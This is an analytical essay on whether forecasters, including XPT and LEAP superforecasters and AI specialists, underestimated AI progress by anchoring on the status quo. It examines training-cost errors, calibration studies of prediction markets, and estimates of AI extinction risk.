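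Other quantities grew exponentially but slowly. XPT participants found that a dollar bought about ten times as much computing every decade, or only 26% more each year. At that rate, straight-line and exponential forecasts hardly differ over the 26 months from the tournament's close to the end of 2024. The share of US work hours in which people use generative AI rose by about 40% in a little over a year. The share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem barely changed.

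Some of the largest errors were on yes-or-no questions with no quantity to extrapolate, such as whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solve a Millennium problem. Forecasters could still anchor on the status quo by relying on how rarely the event had happened before. LEAP's experts and superforecasters seem to have done this on the Millennium problems, since their forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were close to the historical rate of solutions.

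### What the participants wrote

The XPT teams' written summaries are the most direct evidence of how participants reasoned. Some show the anchoring that critics describe, such as claims that training costs had flattened out. In others, participants argued about whether a trend would last, or extrapolated it.

The teams disagreed most clearly about training efficiency on ImageNet, which had improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. One team wrote that such growth usually reverts to the mean, but that continued rapid growth was plausible because the technology was still new. Hadshar reports that most members of another team seem to have assumed the old pace would continue. A third team based its higher forecasts on extending the old trend to a factor of 9,768 by 2030. A fourth thought base rates were little help because stagnation was "just as plausible as further exponential growth".

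The team that expected growth to revert to the mean described 44 as a rate. But 44-fold growth over seven years is

44^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 72% a year

which looks much less extraordinary. Another team's lowest forecasts came from a member who had tried to allow for long periods without improvement. The reference table did have such gaps, but partly because its maintainers rarely updated it, so a gap in the table didn't show that progress had stopped.

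Expecting growth to slow is often sensible. If last year's growth was partly luck, a good forecast for next year is

m + r × (g − m)

where g is last year's growth, m is the average growth over a longer period, and r is the share of the difference that lasts. Suppose last year's growth was 160%, the long-run average is 40% and half the difference lasts. The forecast is then 100% a year, which gives 8-fold growth over three years. Continued growth of 160% would give almost 18-fold.

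Forecasters who expect growth to return to its historical average can predict fast or slow growth, depending on which average they use. According to Epoch AI's Ben Cottier, the cost of final training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022, so a forecaster using that average would have expected very fast growth. Participants who compared AlphaZero with PaLM saw almost no growth in five years, so the same method led them to expect slow growth.

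Todd describes making this kind of compromise in early 2025, when it was unclear whether progress would stay on the faster trend seen since 2024 or return to the older one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

The organisers had merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so these summaries can't show that generalists reasoned worse than specialists. An argument that costs had flattened, for example, may have come from either group.

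### Missing information

For the XPT's spending forecast, a wrong starting figure may explain most of the error. Suppose the superforecasters believed that the largest experiment in 2022 cost $10 million, as some teams wrote, when GPT-4 had actually cost $50 million. If the largest one by the end of 2024 cost $300 million, their forecast of $35 million was too low by a factor of

300 / 35 ≈ 8.6 = 5 × 1.7

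The superforecasters' starting cost was off by a factor of 5. They expected costs to rise 3.5-fold, but costs rose sixfold, so their growth estimate was off by a factor of 1.7. If the largest experiment cost only $150 million, costs rose threefold and the superforecasters slightly overestimated growth. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact costs, but on either assumption the wrong starting figure contributed more to the error than the growth estimate did.

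The same problem affected forecasts about chip prices and the virology test. Many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia table for chip prices, and AI could probably match the expert team on the virology test before the survey closed. These forecasters kept their forecasts close to a present value that was wrong, so better information would have helped them even if their reasoning had stayed the same.

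LEAP is a better test of anchoring because it gives panellists recent results with each question, so missing information can explain less of their error. Both groups' forecasts for FrontierMath were still too low. Their forecasts for later years suggest that they expected growth to slow. For example, both groups expected private investment in AI to grow by about 15% a year until 2027 and 9% a year after that.

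The experts' forecasts of METR's time horizon also implied a sharp slowdown after 2026. The superforecasters stayed closer to the exponential trend, predicting an eight-hour horizon in 2028, not far from the date continued doubling would give.

There is reasonable evidence that LEAP's forecasters expected too little growth even when they knew the current figures. It comes mainly from FrontierMath and a few other questions that AI progress has already resolved early, since nobody yet knows whether investment and time horizons will grow as slowly after 2026 as the panel expected.

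### Whether specialists anchor less

In 2022, the XPT's AI specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for MATH, 80% by the end of 2024, also implied a slowdown. Minerva's score of 50% meant the odds of a correct answer were about 1 to 1, and a score of 80% would make them 4 to 1. The specialists therefore expected the odds to quadruple in about two and a half years, but the odds rose 18-fold.

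Experts also didn't clearly expect faster growth in training costs than superforecasters did. The range of growth rates that Hadshar inferred from the experts' forecasts extended both higher and lower than the superforecasters' range, and both were far below Epoch AI's. Where there are no superforecaster forecasts for comparison, specialists' largest misses were also underestimates of progress. For example, published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem.

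If generalists anchor on the status quo more than specialists do, the gap between the two groups' forecasts of a fast-growing quantity should usually widen the further ahead they forecast. For example, if one group expects growth of 100% a year and the other expects 50%, the first group's forecast will be a third higher for one year ahead and more than three times as high for four years ahead.

The largest disagreement in LEAP doesn't fit this pattern. For driverless taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips, the medians were:

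| | 2027 | 2030 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 42% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 59% |

The experts' forecast is 3.5 times the superforecasters' for 2027 but only 2.5 times for 2030, so the superforecasters expected a slower start and then faster growth than the experts did. The 100% limit on a share explains part of this, but the experts' 20% was still far below that limit. The groups seem to have disagreed mostly about how soon companies would expand, which has little to do with understanding exponential growth.

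On most LEAP questions, the two groups hardly disagreed. Most of the difference seen in 2022 disappeared once both groups had the same background information, which weakens the claim that generalists are especially prone to anchoring. This evidence isn't conclusive, because LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI specialists, and superforecasters may have had the habit in 2022 and since corrected it.

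### Other explanations and how to test them

Forecasters may anchor on the status quo because they are short of time, so they take the current figure and add a bit. Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts rushed. But LEAP's median superforecaster spent about twice as long on each survey as the median expert and gave similar answers. Samotsvety's forecasters, who were paid more than Hypermind's, also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. People who spend more time may differ in other ways, so a proper test would randomly assign forecasters to spend five minutes or an hour on the same question, to see whether more time raises their forecasts.

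Organisers could test whether an outdated reference figure affects forecasts by giving it to half the forecasters and the correct figure to the other half. If the correct figure is five times as high and the second group's forecasts are also five times as high, both groups expect the same growth, and the outdated figure explains the difference between their forecasts.

OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while the AI Digest survey was open, and the median forecast was much lower among people who answered before the announcement than among those who answered after it. This shows how much the starting figure matters, but it doesn't show that anyone anchored, because a rational forecaster would also respond to such news. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to show forecasters a number they know to be irrelevant, such as a two-year-old score beside the current one, and see whether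 their forecasts still moved towards it.

Superforecasters may have underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MMLU because they didn't know what the scores meant or how quickly they tend to rise. This can't be the only explanation, because they also underestimated AI companies' revenue, and they were chosen for their accuracy on questions that included economic ones. Researchers could show people the same series of numbers under different labels, such as benchmark scores, sales of a new product and cells in a dish. If forecasts were equally low under every label, the cause would be the way people extend curves, but if they were low only for the benchmark, it would be what people believe about AI.

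Forecasters may give ranges that are too narrow, with too little probability on extreme results in either direction. Results would then fall outside their ranges on both sides, while a forecaster who anchors on the status quo would be surprised mostly by results far from the present value. We could separate the two explanations by comparing how often results fall above forecasters' 95th percentile and below their 5th, on both slow-moving and fast-moving questions.

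Some forecasters have so far expected more change than occurred, so they did not simply stay near the status quo. XPT superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon capture and green hydrogen, Hypermind's forecasters were too optimistic about progress on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and AI Digest's respondents expected too large a rise in public concern about technology. On carbon capture and hydrogen, the superforecasters may have trusted a trend or a company's plans too much.

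Asking for forecasts in different forms could also help separate the causes. Organisers could ask one group for the value in 2030 and another for the yearly growth rate until then. If the second group says "100% a year" while the first gives a value that implies 40%, people are failing to compound the growth. If both answers imply 40%, people expect slower growth, and teaching them about exponentials won't help.

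### Why expecting little change is often right

Individual XPT participants couldn't beat a forecast of no change across all 38 questions, so a forecaster who leans towards the status quo isn't being foolish. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters not to overpredict change. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that a fair test of long-range expertise should use things that seldom change much, such as national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons, or countries' rankings on GDP and life span. Predicting who will be president of the United States in 25 years would be far too hard. By that standard, generalists' usual methods shouldn't be expected to work well on AI benchmarks, though forecasters may have no better ones.

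Some exponential trends stop. The trend in training compute that OpenAI described in 2018, the best-known exponential trend of the time, would have led to a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024 had it continued. If the largest experiment of 2024 cost $300 million, extrapolating that trend gave a figure too high by a factor of almost 700, while the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of less than nine.

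### A million forecasts on technology and other subjects

A study of about a million forecasts provides evidence that crowds expect too much from technology, the opposite of what the anchoring argument predicts. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University, published it in *PNAS* in October 2026. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, examines forecasts covering 12 subjects and periods from hours to years. They come from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), where people trade contracts on future events.

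The researchers measured calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were highly calibrated overall but too high or too low in some important areas. The platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life.

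Questions about technology and war usually ask whether something new will happen by a certain date. If most of the study's questions on these topics took that form, its result means that people expected too much change, the mistake the Good Judgment Project's training was meant to prevent.

But the finding covers technology as a whole, and AI could be an exception. Suppose a platform gives a 20% chance to each of 100 technology events. Ninety are ordinary events, such as product launches, and nine of those happen. The other ten concern fast-moving AI, and six of those happen. In total, 15 events happen instead of the expected 20, so the platform overestimates how often technology events happen, even though the AI events happen three times as often as it predicted.

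The time left before a question resolves may matter too. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varies with the subject, the time remaining and the combination of the two. A market that is too optimistic about a product launch next month could be too pessimistic about AI three years ahead. People on these platforms can also revise or trade as news arrives, which the XPT's participants couldn't do after October 2022. Most of them are not superforecasters, so the study tests crowds of mixed ability.

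Tabarrok thinks good calibration is as much as anyone could ask of a forecast. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, disagrees, because a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score can be split into three parts that show the difference:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

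Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that are likely from events that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen.

In the example of 100 technology events, the platform's calibration error is (0.20 − 0.15)² = 0.0025. Its resolution is 0 because it gives every event the same chance. The uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the platform's Brier score is 0.13. A forecaster who gave the AI events a 60% chance and the others 10% would score 0.105. Nearly all of that improvement comes from knowing which technologies are advancing quickly. Any advantage specialists have over generalists may be of this kind, and a study of average calibration can't detect it.

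### How forecasters have revised their views

A forecaster whose estimate reflects everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise it. A long run of revisions in the same direction is therefore a sign that people are adjusting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues found that over five years, estimates of when AGI will arrive moved from around mid-century towards the near term. On Metaculus, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five. In the surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116 between one survey and the next.

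This looks like underreaction by both specialists and crowds of generalists. But the same surprise, the rapid progress of language models, probably prompted most of these revisions. That makes them weaker evidence of a habit of underreacting than revisions prompted by many separate surprises would be.

Between LEAP's first survey and its eighth, superforecasters' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as experts' did, though it started lower. The superforecasters may have been anchoring on the status quo in 2025, but a year later they were adjusting faster than the experts.

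Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes about the field, has also changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote that they were now close. AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. (He works with a company that makes one such system, so he has an interest in the subject.)

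De Neufville still thinks his earlier claim was probably true when he made it. He had doubted that language models were the right tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind when they succeeded on open mathematics problems. A better grasp of exponential growth might not have helped him much, since his doubt was about what kinds of things these models could do.

### Whether anchoring explains the gap on extinction

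Even if superforecasters were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, correcting that mistake wouldn't bring their estimates of extinction risk up to the specialists'. After the XPT, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed society as profoundly. Hadshar reports the median estimates of human extinction by 2100, alongside the same people's original estimates of extinction caused by AI:

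| | Original estimate | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI specialists | 2% | 6% |

When the superforecasters assumed early AGI, their estimate more than quadrupled to 1%, so their doubts about the speed of progress had lowered their original estimate. But 1% was still only half of what the specialists had estimated without that assumption. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

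When FRI instead asked participants to suppose that AI had made the world economy grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the median probability of extinction was 1% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists, narrowing the gap to a factor of three. These answers came from an unpaid survey of 78 superforecasters and about 23 specialists, which worded the extinction question slightly differently from the tournament. On these figures, most of the remaining disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, which a failure to extrapolate can't explain.
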